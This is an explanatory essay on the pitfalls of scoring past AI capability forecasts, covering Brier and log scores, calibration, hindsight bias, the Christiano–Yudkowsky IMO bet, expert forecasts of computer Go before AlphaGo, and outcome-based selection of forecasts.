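# Pitfalls in retrospectively scoring AI capability forecasts

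## What it takes to score a forecast

An AI capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do and by when. Researchers give such forecasts in surveys, traders price them in prediction markets, and many other people make them in essays and interviews. Scoring a forecast retrospectively means working out how close it came after its date has passed. People do this partly to learn whom to trust and partly to win arguments about whether experts have always been too optimistic or keep underestimating AI. Settling such an argument takes more than a list of old predictions and a list of what happened since, even when the predictions were unusually careful.

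### One forecast, taken apart

In February 2022, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote down the terms of a disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, another long-standing writer on AI risk. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) set out the claim that an AI could win gold at any of the four International Mathematical Olympiads (IMOs) from 2022 to 2025. The IMO is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six very hard problems, and about one in twelve wins gold. Christiano gave the claim a probability of 8%. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%", which Christiano later fixed at exactly 16%, because the credit a forecaster can earn depends on having a definite number.

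A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide how the question comes out. The AI had to exist before the contest it entered, and it had to work under the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge for AI systems. Yudkowsky disliked that challenge's requirement that the system be open source before the first day, and he stood by the 16% only for the technical capability existing by the end of 2025. He and Christiano had therefore forecast slightly different things. On the prediction market that tracked the bet, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano called "end of 2025" versus "before the 2025 IMO" the largest point of confusion, and asked that the question be resolved by the second reading.

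In July 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reported that Google DeepMind's model had solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems within the 4.5-hour limit, scoring 35 out of 42 points. The Olympiad's coordinators graded the answers by the criteria they use for students, but did not vouch for the system or process behind them. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced a gold-level result that it said was achieved under the same rules as human contestants (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). One commenter under Christiano's post doubted that the OpenAI announcement alone met the standards of the bet. The market eventually resolved to yes, which Christiano confirmed.

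Nearly identical questions had different outcomes. A market titled *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* resolved to no on 29 July 2025 because the winning models were experimental and unavailable to the public. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) stayed open after the July result. A forecaster who gave 8% to each version would have been surprised or not depending on whether the question required the AI to be publicly accessible or open-source.

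### The Brier score and the log score

With a probability and a yes-or-no outcome in hand, the arithmetic is short. The most common rule comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to "play the system" by announcing something other than what they believed. For yes-or-no questions the modern form is

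$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - x_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the stated probability for event $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's original adds up the squared errors for "rain" and for "no rain" separately, so its scale runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the modern number.)

The log score looks only at the probability $q_i$ that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened:

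$$\text{log score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q_i$$

The log score is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With base-2 logarithms, the score is measured in bits, and halving the probability you gave to what happened lowers it by one bit.

Here are three invented forecasts, all with the same deadline, the last of them a confident miss.

| Invented forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared error | Log score (bits) |
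|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI passes a national bar exam | 80% | Yes | 0.04 | −0.32 |
| A laundry-folding robot goes on sale | 30% | No | 0.09 | −0.51 |
| An AI-written song reaches the top forty | 5% | Yes | 0.90 | −4.32 |
| Mean | | | 0.34 | −1.72 |

For the robot question, the log score uses 70%, the probability assigned to "no". The song question accounts for nearly all of the penalty under both rules. Someone who answered 50% all three times would have scored 0.25 and −1, better than this forecaster, even though this forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions.

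Squared error and the log score diverge as confidence grows. If the forecaster had given the song 0.1% instead of 5%, the squared error would have risen only from 0.90 to just under 1, but the log score would have fallen from −4.32 to −9.97. At 0% the log score is minus infinity, and the forecaster's average stays there however good the later forecasts are. This matters for AI because disputes about it tend to involve events that somebody thought very unlikely. In the Olympiad bet, the squared errors are 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, a gap that looks small. The log scores differ by exactly one bit, and Christiano had proposed settling the bet by that difference. Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit if an AI took gold, and Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit (the logarithm of 0.92/0.84) if none did.

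Both rules reward honesty, in the sense that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. For the Brier score this takes one line. Suppose you believe an event has probability $b$ and announce $p$. Your expected squared error is

$$b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 = b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$$

and only the last term depends on what you announce, so the best choice is $p = b$. If you believe 10% and round it down to "never", your expected error goes from 0.09 to 0.10. The penalty is small, but it always points the same way, and Brier thought a little experience with the score would soon cure forecasters of putting down only zeros and ones.

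### Calibration and baselines

A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. Brier sorted 85 rain forecasts into five probability bands and compared each band with how often it rained. It rained more often in the higher bands, but the frequencies didn't match the stated probabilities, and he concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Sets of AI forecasts are seldom that large. When Levermore (2023) drew a calibration curve for researchers' forecasts of 32 AI milestones, the point at 50% was based on seven milestones and the point at 90% on one.

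A forecaster can also be well calibrated without being informative. Where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Useful forecasts move towards 0% or 100% and stay calibrated. The Brier score combines calibration and informativeness in one number, so you can't tell from the score alone which of them a forecaster has.

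A score also doesn't show whether the questions were hard. Judging that requires a baseline forecast, which applies a simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", to the same questions. Brier's worked example has ten real forecasts of rain or no rain, and it rained on three of those occasions. On his doubled scale, where lower is better, the forecaster scored 0.19. Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.42, and saying 20% every time, as a climate record might suggest, would have scored 0.44, so the forecaster could evidently tell wet days from dry ones.

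Now take Levermore's 32 milestones, which come from a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers. The researchers' median forecasts earned a Brier score of 0.21 on the ordinary scale, and Levermore, noting that constant answers of 50% would score 0.25, judged that they had done a fairly good job. But 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by Levermore's count, and a constant answer of 31% would also have scored about 0.21. That comparison is a bit unfair, since nobody in 2016 knew the figure would be 31%. It turns out not to matter much. Levermore estimated that the researchers expected about 9 milestones to fall, or 28%, and spreading that 28% evenly over all 32 gives 0.22. So on this scoring the researchers were roughly right about how much would happen, and their views about *which* milestones would fall first added very little. (Levermore rounded the probabilities in a way that penalised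 the researchers, so the true picture is probably somewhat kinder.)

Good forecasters can fail to beat simple baselines. In 2022 a tournament on threats to humanity collected predictions from 169 subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in such tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, individual participants failed to beat either "no change" or simple trend extrapolation on the 38 questions with known answers. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and "no change" is hard to beat on such questions. It would have done terribly on the question of AI winning Olympiad gold, to which the superforecasters gave 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Scores from different sets of questions therefore can't be compared as though they measured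 the same skill.

### Why a 10% forecast survives the event

Christiano gave the event an 8% chance, and it happened. That single result doesn't prove his forecast wrong, because events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff made the general point in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He wrote that nobody can disprove a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7% or 98.6%, and that history refutes only an estimate of 100%, since the war didn't happen. For an event that did happen, the only refuted estimate is 0%.

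If a forecaster correctly gives each of ten independent events a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. A critic who reviews the list afterwards will therefore find an "error" more often than not, even though the forecaster made none. Three or more of the events would happen about 7% of the time, so suspicion becomes reasonable at that point. But even a cluster of surprises can be weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks, because AI milestones are not independent and one good method may deliver several at once.

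Evidence can still bear on low probabilities. The gold medal favours Yudkowsky, who gave it 16%, over Christiano, who gave it 8%, by two to one. The dispute is over how much that ratio should change an observer's trust in the two men. Christiano first wrote that an observer who had trusted them equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. A commenter replied that this was far too strong, given how little effort either had put into the question, and suggested something like 1.05 times. Christiano largely agreed and moved the doubling to a footnote. Three years before the result, he had also put on record that a win would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and would suggest that his error bars were too narrow. Few forecasters state in advance how a result would change their views, and doing so leaves much less room to decide afterwards what the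 result meant.

Luck also affects how a forecast scores, because gold is a threshold. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, that the sixth was far harder, and that five was just enough for gold. If one of the five had been harder, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano's 8% forecast would have looked fine.

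### Hindsight bias

A scorer knows how things turned out, and Fischhoff's experiments measured how this knowledge distorts judgement. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group learned nothing about the result. Four other groups each read a final sentence that gave a different outcome as the true one, so most of them read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

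Students who did not know the result gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38.4%, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events and several groups of students. In all 24, students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported result also affected how relevant they considered particular details. On a seven-point scale, they rated the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.78 if told the British had won, and at 4.11 if told the Gurkhas had.

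Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, students had to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In a third, they had to guess the answers of other students who did not know the result, and the gap was 8.7 points.

People also misremember their own forecasts after learning what happened. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to estimate the probability of fifteen possible results of each trip, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to reproduce their estimates. For events that the students believed had happened, about three-quarters of them mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. This share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three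 to six months. The effect was weaker for events that they thought had not happened, where 57% mostly remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

Misremembering forecasts can make a track record look better than it was. Fischhoff and Beyth imagine a judge who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers saying 50%. If the event happened, the squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25 with no improvement in the forecasting. In their data, 10% of the events to which students had given no chance in their written predictions happened, as far as the students knew. But in the remembered predictions, hardly any events given less than a 30% chance happened.

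The general size of the effect is less certain than these numbers suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the 1975 study. One, with 890 participants, found a clear effect, and two lower-profile attempts in 2024 and 2025 failed. Even if the effect is small, there is good reason to work from written forecasts, because a remembered probability is poor evidence. The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999) said that checking whether analysts remember their judgements accurately requires a number stated at the time and an outcome that nobody can dispute, and it found that the agency's estimates seldom met both conditions. It also suggested asking whether the opposite of a given result would have been a surprise, which is a good question for anyone who now finds it obvious that computers would master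 Go when they did.

Evaluating past forecasts requires recording them, interpreting their wording, judging whether the predicted events happened, measuring the results, computing a score and explaining the forecast errors. A mistake at any step carries through to the final evaluation, where readers can take it for a fact about the forecasters.

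## What experts expected of computer Go before AlphaGo

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Accounts of the match often add that experts had thought such a win was ten years away, and people cite this as proof that AI forecasters are too cautious. The original claim can be traced, and it is weaker than the version most people have heard.

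In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A weaker player may start with extra stones on the board, called a handicap, so the number of stones a program needs against a strong human measures how far behind it is. Good amateurs hold dan ranks, each worth about one handicap stone. Professionals have their own dan ranks, from 1 to 9, which are much closer together in strength.

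### How "maybe ten years" became "at least ten"

In early 2014, the Go program Crazy Stone beat Norimoto Yoda, a Japanese grandmaster, with a four-stone handicap. Alan Levinovitz, reporting for Wired, then asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program, when a machine would win without a handicap. The blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) quotes his answer as "I think maybe ten years," followed by "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz called the caveat wise and thought that even ten years might be too optimistic.

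The website Big Think soon dropped both hedges in a short summary of the Wired article, writing that "experts" predicted computer dominance was "at least 10 years out". It also said these experts based their prediction on the difficulty of predicting top professionals' moves. In Wired, that difficulty was a separate finding by Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist, and the passage includes no forecast from him.

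DeepMind announced AlphaGo on 27 January 2016, after the program had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, in a closed match the previous October. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, wrote that experts had predicted "at least another 10 years" before a computer could beat an elite professional. They named no expert and gave no source, so they may have meant people besides Coulom. A day later, Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, quoted the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna as saying that "many experts" had not expected such a win within the decade, and Conn's own text extended the claim to "most AI researchers". MIT Technology Review reported in its headline that AlphaGo had mastered the game a decade earlier than expected.

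Coulom's reluctant guess had come to be presented as the view of most of the profession, with "maybe ten" years changed to "at least ten". The implied date also moved later. Ten years from Coulom's 2014 remark is 2024, but someone reading "another 10 years" in January 2016 would naturally think of 2026.

Coulom's guess was also out of date by then. More than half a year after he made it, in December 2014, two teams independently published neural networks that predicted expert players' moves (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2016, *Human vs. Computer Go*). The first network predicted 41–44% of moves correctly, and DeepMind's, released ten days later, predicted 55%. That month MIT Technology Review ran an article under the title, as listed by the Chess Programming Wiki, that neural networks "Look Set to Thrash" the best human players. Coulom's remark is fair evidence of what one leading programmer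 thought in early 2014, but poor evidence of what specialists expected just before AlphaGo.

### The forecasts that carry a date

The oldest forecast that people still quote dates from 1997, just after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go enthusiast, told a New York Times reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go, or even longer. In a 2016 article that the Deccan Herald reprinted, the reporter called this the prevailing wisdom of the time, and Hut conceded that he had been "way off". (A 2014 retelling, *Notch one more for computers*, credits the hundred years to the newspaper article and leaves Hut out.)

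This was probably not the prevailing view among people who worked on the problem. In the same year, Darren Cook asked computer Go enthusiasts when programs would reach a strong amateur level and when they would beat the world champion. According to *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012), John Tromp, a researcher and amateur player, found the guesses so optimistic that he bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. He won the match in 2010 by four games to none, then lost a rematch in January 2012 by three to one. The optimists lost the bet, but their forecast for this milestone was off by only about a year.

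Feng-hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, made his forecast in *Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007), an article for engineers. Levinovitz reported that Hsu had said "much the same thing" as Coulom, which would put victory around 2017. But in *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game*, Reliable Plant's press summary of the article, "within a decade" refers to when Hsu expected hardware a million times more powerful than Deep Blue to be possible, in the form of a special-purpose computer. If Levinovitz's reading is right, Hsu's date was excellent, but his reasoning was still flawed. He wanted to search moves by brute force, as Deep Blue had done. He doubted that Monte Carlo methods, which AlphaGo later used, would matter much. These methods judge a position by playing out many semi-random games from it. Levinovitz also cited Hsu as a warning against predictions, which is odd because in 2014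 the ten-year forecast still had three years left.

Two more forecasts are from 2011. In *New Heuristics for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, a doctoral thesis that Coulom supervised, Huang (2011) reports that people had begun to believe programs would defeat the top players "after ten or twenty years". Aja Huang, who later worked on AlphaGo, was describing other people's opinion, and it isn't clear whether the years run from 2011 or from the arrival of the new search methods in 2006. The programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in playing strength and projected that programs would reach superhuman level in four years.

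Yamashita's forecast appears in an essay that Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy and forecasting, published in early 2016, between AlphaGo's two matches. Brundage also recalled that at a conference in 2015 he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. According to another account Brundage passed on, game AI experts at a gathering around the same time generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or someone else could speed up progress.

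The table puts these forecasts beside the others from before 2016.

| Year | Who | Event | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Piet Hut | A computer beats humans at Go | 2097 or later |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | A machine beats the best players | About 2017 |
| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | The trend reaches superhuman play | 2015 |
| 2011 | Aja Huang, reporting a common belief | Programs defeat the top players | 2021–2031, if counted from 2011 |
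| 2012 | Audience at a computing conference | Computers win at Go (loosely worded) | Mostly 2022 or later; one person said sooner |
| 2014 | Rémi Coulom | A machine wins without a handicap | About 2024 |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom, philosopher | A program beats the world champion, if the pace holds | About 2024 |
| 2015 | Michael Bowling | Superhuman Go AI exists | 2020 at the latest |

The table omits an article by three specialists because their forecast has no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), two of whom had long worked on Go programs at the University of Alberta, noted that progress had slowed in recent years and wrote that programs would "eventually" match human grandmasters. This forecast can't be scored as early or late, but it is evidence against the idea that specialists thought the problem hopeless.

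The size of each forecast's error depends on which event counts as success. Fan Hui, whom AlphaGo beat in October 2015, was a 2-dan professional and far from the top. Lee Sedol was near the top, but even after beating him AlphaGo ranked second in one online ranking, behind the Chinese player Ke Jie. Grace (2020) therefore treats 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, as a reasonable date for play at the top human level in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. By that standard, Yamashita's forecast was two years early and Hsu's had the correct year. Measured against the Lee Sedol match, each was off by one year. Coulom's and Bostrom's forecasts were seven or eight years too late, depending on the standard.

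Bowling gave an upper limit and Coulom a rough central guess, so the gap between "five" and "ten" may overstate how much they disagreed. Bowling's answer is also weaker evidence than a prediction printed in advance, because it is known only from Brundage's recollection after AlphaGo had won.

### The show of hands in 2012

One episode looks much more like a survey. In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) celebrated the centenary of Alan Turing's birth, and 33 winners of its Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, were due to attend. During a panel, the moderator asked when computers would win at Go, putting the question first to Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess. The moderator then polled the audience, starting at 90 years and coming down in steps of ten. A reasonable number of people raised their hands at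 ten years. Only one man stood for less than ten, to general laughter. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than four years later.

The poll is hard to interpret. When the moderator called out "10 years", some people probably took it to mean "within ten years" and others "about ten years from now". Anyone in the first group who raised a hand was correct, but some of them may have lowered it at "less than ten" because they thought the moderator now meant something much sooner. The count of one correct answer in the whole room depends on how many people read the question each way, which the recording can't show.

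Thompson had also just warned the audience against optimism. Before the vote, he recalled a computer chess championship around 1980 where the participants guessed when a machine would beat the world chess champion, and said that everyone but him had been far too optimistic. His own guess was 2011, which was 14 years too pessimistic, since Deep Blue won in 1997. A warning from someone so eminent made it harder to stand up for an early date, and a public vote encourages people to look at their neighbours. Counting down from 90 may have pushed the answers later still.

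Many people in the room never raised a hand. They might have thought that computers would still lose after a century, had no opinion, or preferred not to give one in public. Most of the famous guests were known for work in other parts of computer science, such as cryptography and the design of the internet. The vote suggests that an early win for computers was an unpopular view in that room, but it isn't enough to calculate a median forecast, and it is very weak evidence of what people who followed computer Go expected.

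### What the trend in playing strength implied

People who followed computer Go could extrapolate from a trend. Zen, the strongest program of the period, ranked 1-dan on a popular Go server in 2009, 3-dan in 2010, 4-dan in 2011 and 5-dan in 2012. It gained slightly more than one rank a year, close to the rate of one rank a year that Bostrom gave in 2014.

Projecting when programs would match the best professionals requires the gap between them as well as the pace of improvement. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* counts one amateur rank as one stone and one professional rank as a third of a stone, which puts a 9-dan professional level with an amateur 9-dan. It values a handicap of $n$ stones at $n - \tfrac{1}{2}$ stones. In March 2012, Zen beat Takemiya Masaki, a 9-dan professional, with a four-stone handicap (American Go E-Journal,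 *Zen Computer Go Program Beats Takemiya With Just 4 Stones*, 2012). That result places Zen at about $9 - 3.5 = 5.5$ amateur dan, 3.5 stones below the best professionals. At one stone a year, programs would close that gap around September 2015.

Two years later, in 2014, the handicap was still four stones when Crazy Stone beat Yoda. Lee and colleagues report that until AlphaGo appeared, the strongest program could beat a top professional with a four-stone handicap but lost with three. A forecast made in 2014 therefore depended heavily on whether the forecaster expected the earlier pace of improvement to return.

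| Starting point | Assumed pace | Level with a 9-dan professional |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | One stone a year | September 2015 |
| Early 2014 | One stone a year, the earlier pace | Second half of 2017 |
| Early 2014 | Half a stone a year, the average since 2010 | Early 2021 |
| Early 2014 | None, as in the previous two years | Never |

Coulom's forecast of ten years implies progress of about a third of a stone a year. That was pessimistic in 2014 but not absurd, since the most recent evidence showed no progress. Bostrom's decade is harder to explain. He assumed that programs would keep improving by one rank a year, which would close a gap of 3.5 stones in less than four years. He may have counted each professional rank as a full step, which would make the gap roughly ten steps.

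These dates are rough. The starting strength is based on a few games, and the ranks come from systems that don't match well. Commenters under *Computers are very good at the game of Go* argued that Zen's 5-dan rank on the server was worth only about 3-dan in European tournaments. Lee and colleagues add that people tend to play one or two levels below their strength when they first face a new program, which would make the program look stronger than it is. An error of two stones moves the dates by two years at the faster pace and by four at the slower one. Even so, someone who trusted the long-run trend in 2012 would have expected the milestone between 2013 and 2018, and few people seem to have said so publicly.

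### Hardware, team size and the size of the jump

Brundage thought that much of the surprise at AlphaGo came from comparing unlike things. Earlier programs were the work of one or two people using modest machines. AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20, several of them experts in computer Go, and its largest version ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. In DeepMind's own tests, changing only the hardware moved the program from a rating of about 2,200 to well over 3,000 on the Elo scale, which is calculated from game results. That spans the range from amateur to professional. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of human games. Brundage's conclusion was that observers should adjust for hardware, data and effort before deciding how much faster than expected the underlying methods had improved. (Correcting forecasts for computing power is a wider problem than Go.)

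Lee and colleagues, several of whom had built Go programs, estimated how long it would take to repeat the project with four graphics chips, which a university team might have. Training AlphaGo's three neural networks would take 362.5 days, and generating the games it played against itself would take another 2,411 days on optimistic assumptions. A single attempt would take over seven and a half years. So "maybe ten years" may have been a sensible estimate for the small teams that Coulom knew, but it did not account for a large company deciding to spend money on the problem. In 2014, one reader of *The Mystery of Go* commented that ten more years should be enough, but that prediction was hard because the budget for Go research was so small.

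Money doesn't explain everything, though, because the methods had clearly improved too. A version of AlphaGo running on a single machine won 494 of 495 games against the leading programs, and according to Silver and Hassabis, AlphaGo beat them even after giving them four free moves. That machine was powerful, so the comparison isn't quite equal, but it was far less powerful than the full cluster. AlphaGo also beat existing programs when it chose its moves using only a neural network, without searching, which Brundage himself considered one of the most interesting results.

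AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs. In mid-2016, according to the forum post *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, Zen beat a 6-dan professional with two stones, a first for a commercial program. On the conversion above, that puts Zen at about 6.5 dan, only one stone better than in 2012. In July 2017, Zen and a Taiwanese program called CGI each won two games without a handicap against a 9-dan professional, according to a list kept by computer-go.info. Other programs thus reached this level about 16 months after the Lee Sedol match, close to the date one would have predicted in 2014 by extrapolating the old pace. But by then every programmer could read how DeepMind had built AlphaGo, and without it they would probably have taken longer.

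AlphaGo arrived roughly on schedule, extrapolating from the trend as of 2012. Compared with the standings in 2015, it was well ahead of schedule, because it gained about four stones at once after three years in which no program had gained any. Brundage accepted that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years early based on reported performance, but he doubted that it beat a trend properly adjusted for the new resources. He admitted that hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully enough to tell.

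The surprise was real at the time. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". Lee and colleagues wrote of "shock waves" among professional players and AI researchers. Brundage granted that some experts were surprised and that Coulom was "hardly ignorant" of the subject. But he disputed that they spoke for everyone, since he and others had said publicly before the announcement that Coulom was too pessimistic. Brundage also assembled his counterexamples after the result was known, which weakens them as evidence.

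Brundage knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on the future of computer Go, and no systematic survey of Go specialists from before 2016 is known today, so nobody can say what the typical specialist expected. The surviving forecasts from 2011 to 2015 come from a handful of people who were answering slightly different questions, and they imply dates from 2015 to 2031. Some well-informed people expected to wait about another decade, while others expected a win within five years. A scorer who records "experts thought it was at least ten years away" as a single failed forecast is therefore grading a claim that no identifiable group of experts made.

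## Forecasts that were never made, recorded or remembered

People quote Rémi Coulom's guess about Go because AlphaGo won two years after he made it. If programs still needed four handicap stones, hardly anyone would remember the guess or count it as a success for experts. Choosing forecasts to examine based on what later happened is selection on the outcome, and it can make a perfect forecaster look incompetent.

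### Scoring only the milestones that happened

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 1,000 AI milestones, and 100 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated. A critic then collects the 100 milestones that happened, points out that the forecaster thought every one of them unlikely, and works out a Brier score of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. On all 1,000 milestones, the same forecaster scores

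$$\frac{100 \times 0.9^2 + 900 \times 0.1^2}{1000} = 0.09$$

Now add two rivals with no knowledge of the subject, an enthusiast who says 90% to everything and a sceptic who says 0%.

| Forecaster | The 100 that happened | The 900 that did not | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says 10% each time | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Says 90% each time | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Says 0% each time | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

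The enthusiast wins easily on the milestones that happened, and the sceptic wins on the rest. The calibrated forecaster comes first only when all the milestones are scored together. Scoring the two groups separately doesn't help. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. In this example, the calibrated forecaster's probabilities look far too low for the milestones that happened and somewhat too high for the rest, so people who think experts are too cautious and people who think they are too excited can both find support in the same record.

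In practice people remember some of the misses. Suppose commentators look back at every milestone that happened and at one in twenty of those that didn't. They review 100 events and 45 non-events, and in that sample the things given a 10% chance happened 69% of the time. A forecaster who wants to impress these commentators should say 69% while believing 10%. More generally, if you believe an event has probability $b$, and people check non-events only a fraction $k$ as often as events, the announcement with the best expected score is

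$$p = \frac{b}{b + k(1-b)}$$

With $k = 1$ this is $b$, the honest answer. With $k = 0$ it is always 100%.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem, drawing on earlier work by Gneiting and Ranjan. Statisticians call a score "proper" if it rewards honesty, as the Brier and log scores do. If you multiply a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome, it generally stops being proper, and forecasters do best by shifting their stated probabilities towards the outcomes that carry more weight. Scoring only the disasters, or only the breakthroughs, is the extreme case. When only disasters are scored, a forecaster who always predicts calamity can look wiser than an honest one.

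A simulation by Lerch and colleagues shows how strong the effect can be. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a good forecaster can know and a larger part that is noise. The first forecaster knows the knowable part and uses it as the forecast. The second knows nothing and always predicts the average, zero. The third, the "extremist", knows as much as the first but always adds 2.5, which is far too much when 95% of outcomes fall below 1.64. Over all 10,000 cases, their mean squared errors were 0.67, 0.99 and 6.96 respectively. On the top 5% of outcomes alone, the extremist had the lowest error, at 1.61, compared with 2.12 for the first forecaster and 4.30 for the second.

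The effect disappears when the knowable part is large compared with the noise, because a well-informed forecaster then predicts the extreme cases too. AI breakthroughs several years away are probably much closer to the case where noise dominates.

To score forecasts of rare events validly, scorers must group them by what the forecaster said, as a calibration check does, and never by what happened. They can still emphasize extreme results, provided that the weights don't depend on the outcome. For a forecast of a quantity, such as a benchmark score, one method computes a Brier score for every threshold the quantity might cross and gives the high thresholds more weight, even when the result was low. Under this rule, the extremist in the simulation dropped back to last place. For yes-or-no milestones, scorers can decide beforehand that, say, an AI proof of a famous conjecture counts ten times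 as much as a benchmark record, and apply that weight whether or not the proof arrives. The extra weighting may not be worth the trouble, since Lerch and colleagues found that in most of their tests the ordinary log score was at least as good at picking out the better forecaster.

### Four gaps in the record

All of this assumes that the scorer has every forecast. For AI, many are missing, and the reason they are missing affects the verdict.

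Some developments in AI go unscored because nobody made forecasts about them. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 shocked even researchers who worked on language. *Mo Putera's Shortform* quotes Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI, who recalled that many of the problems researchers were working on "just disappeared" in a day, and that everybody at a leading conference a week later was still in shock. Few people, if any, had published a date for a fluent general-purpose chatbot. The closest forecast is perhaps Ray Kurzweil's prediction that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, which is a different and stricter event. A scorer who uses only the questions people asked will therefore leave ChatGPT out and make forecasters look less surprised by AI than they were. Adding it afterwards as a failed forecast would also be wrong, because not publishing a date isn't the same as forecasting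 a 0% chance, and nobody published dates for countless other inventions that never came.

Other forecasts stay private, as Michael Bowling's estimate for Go nearly did. In October 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, avoid a strip of the region where they might have been. Two days later, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses, including Tim Santens's remark that he had thought such a result "complete science fiction". He reported that belief only after it had proved wrong. Losing private forecasts probably makes experts look more surprised than they were, because those closest to the work often know about unpublished results and may not be free to talk. Recovering the forecasts from memory introduces a different bias, which depends on who is asking,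 since a call for reactions to a shock attracts people who were shocked and a dispute over who was right attracts people who say they knew.

People also forget some published forecasts. In 2024, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, during 2025. None did. In November 2026, less than eleven months after that deadline, an Anthropic employee working with the company's Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. McLau's forecast was wrong, but it was much closer than the statement in Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* that AI is "still nowhere near being able to solve major open problems in math". The magazine's sentence is more fun to quote after the proof, although it describes the present and gives no date. People tend to remember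 confident dismissals that were followed by a breakthrough and grand promises that came to nothing. They forget duller forecasts that were roughly right, so forecasters as a group look more extreme and less accurate than they were.

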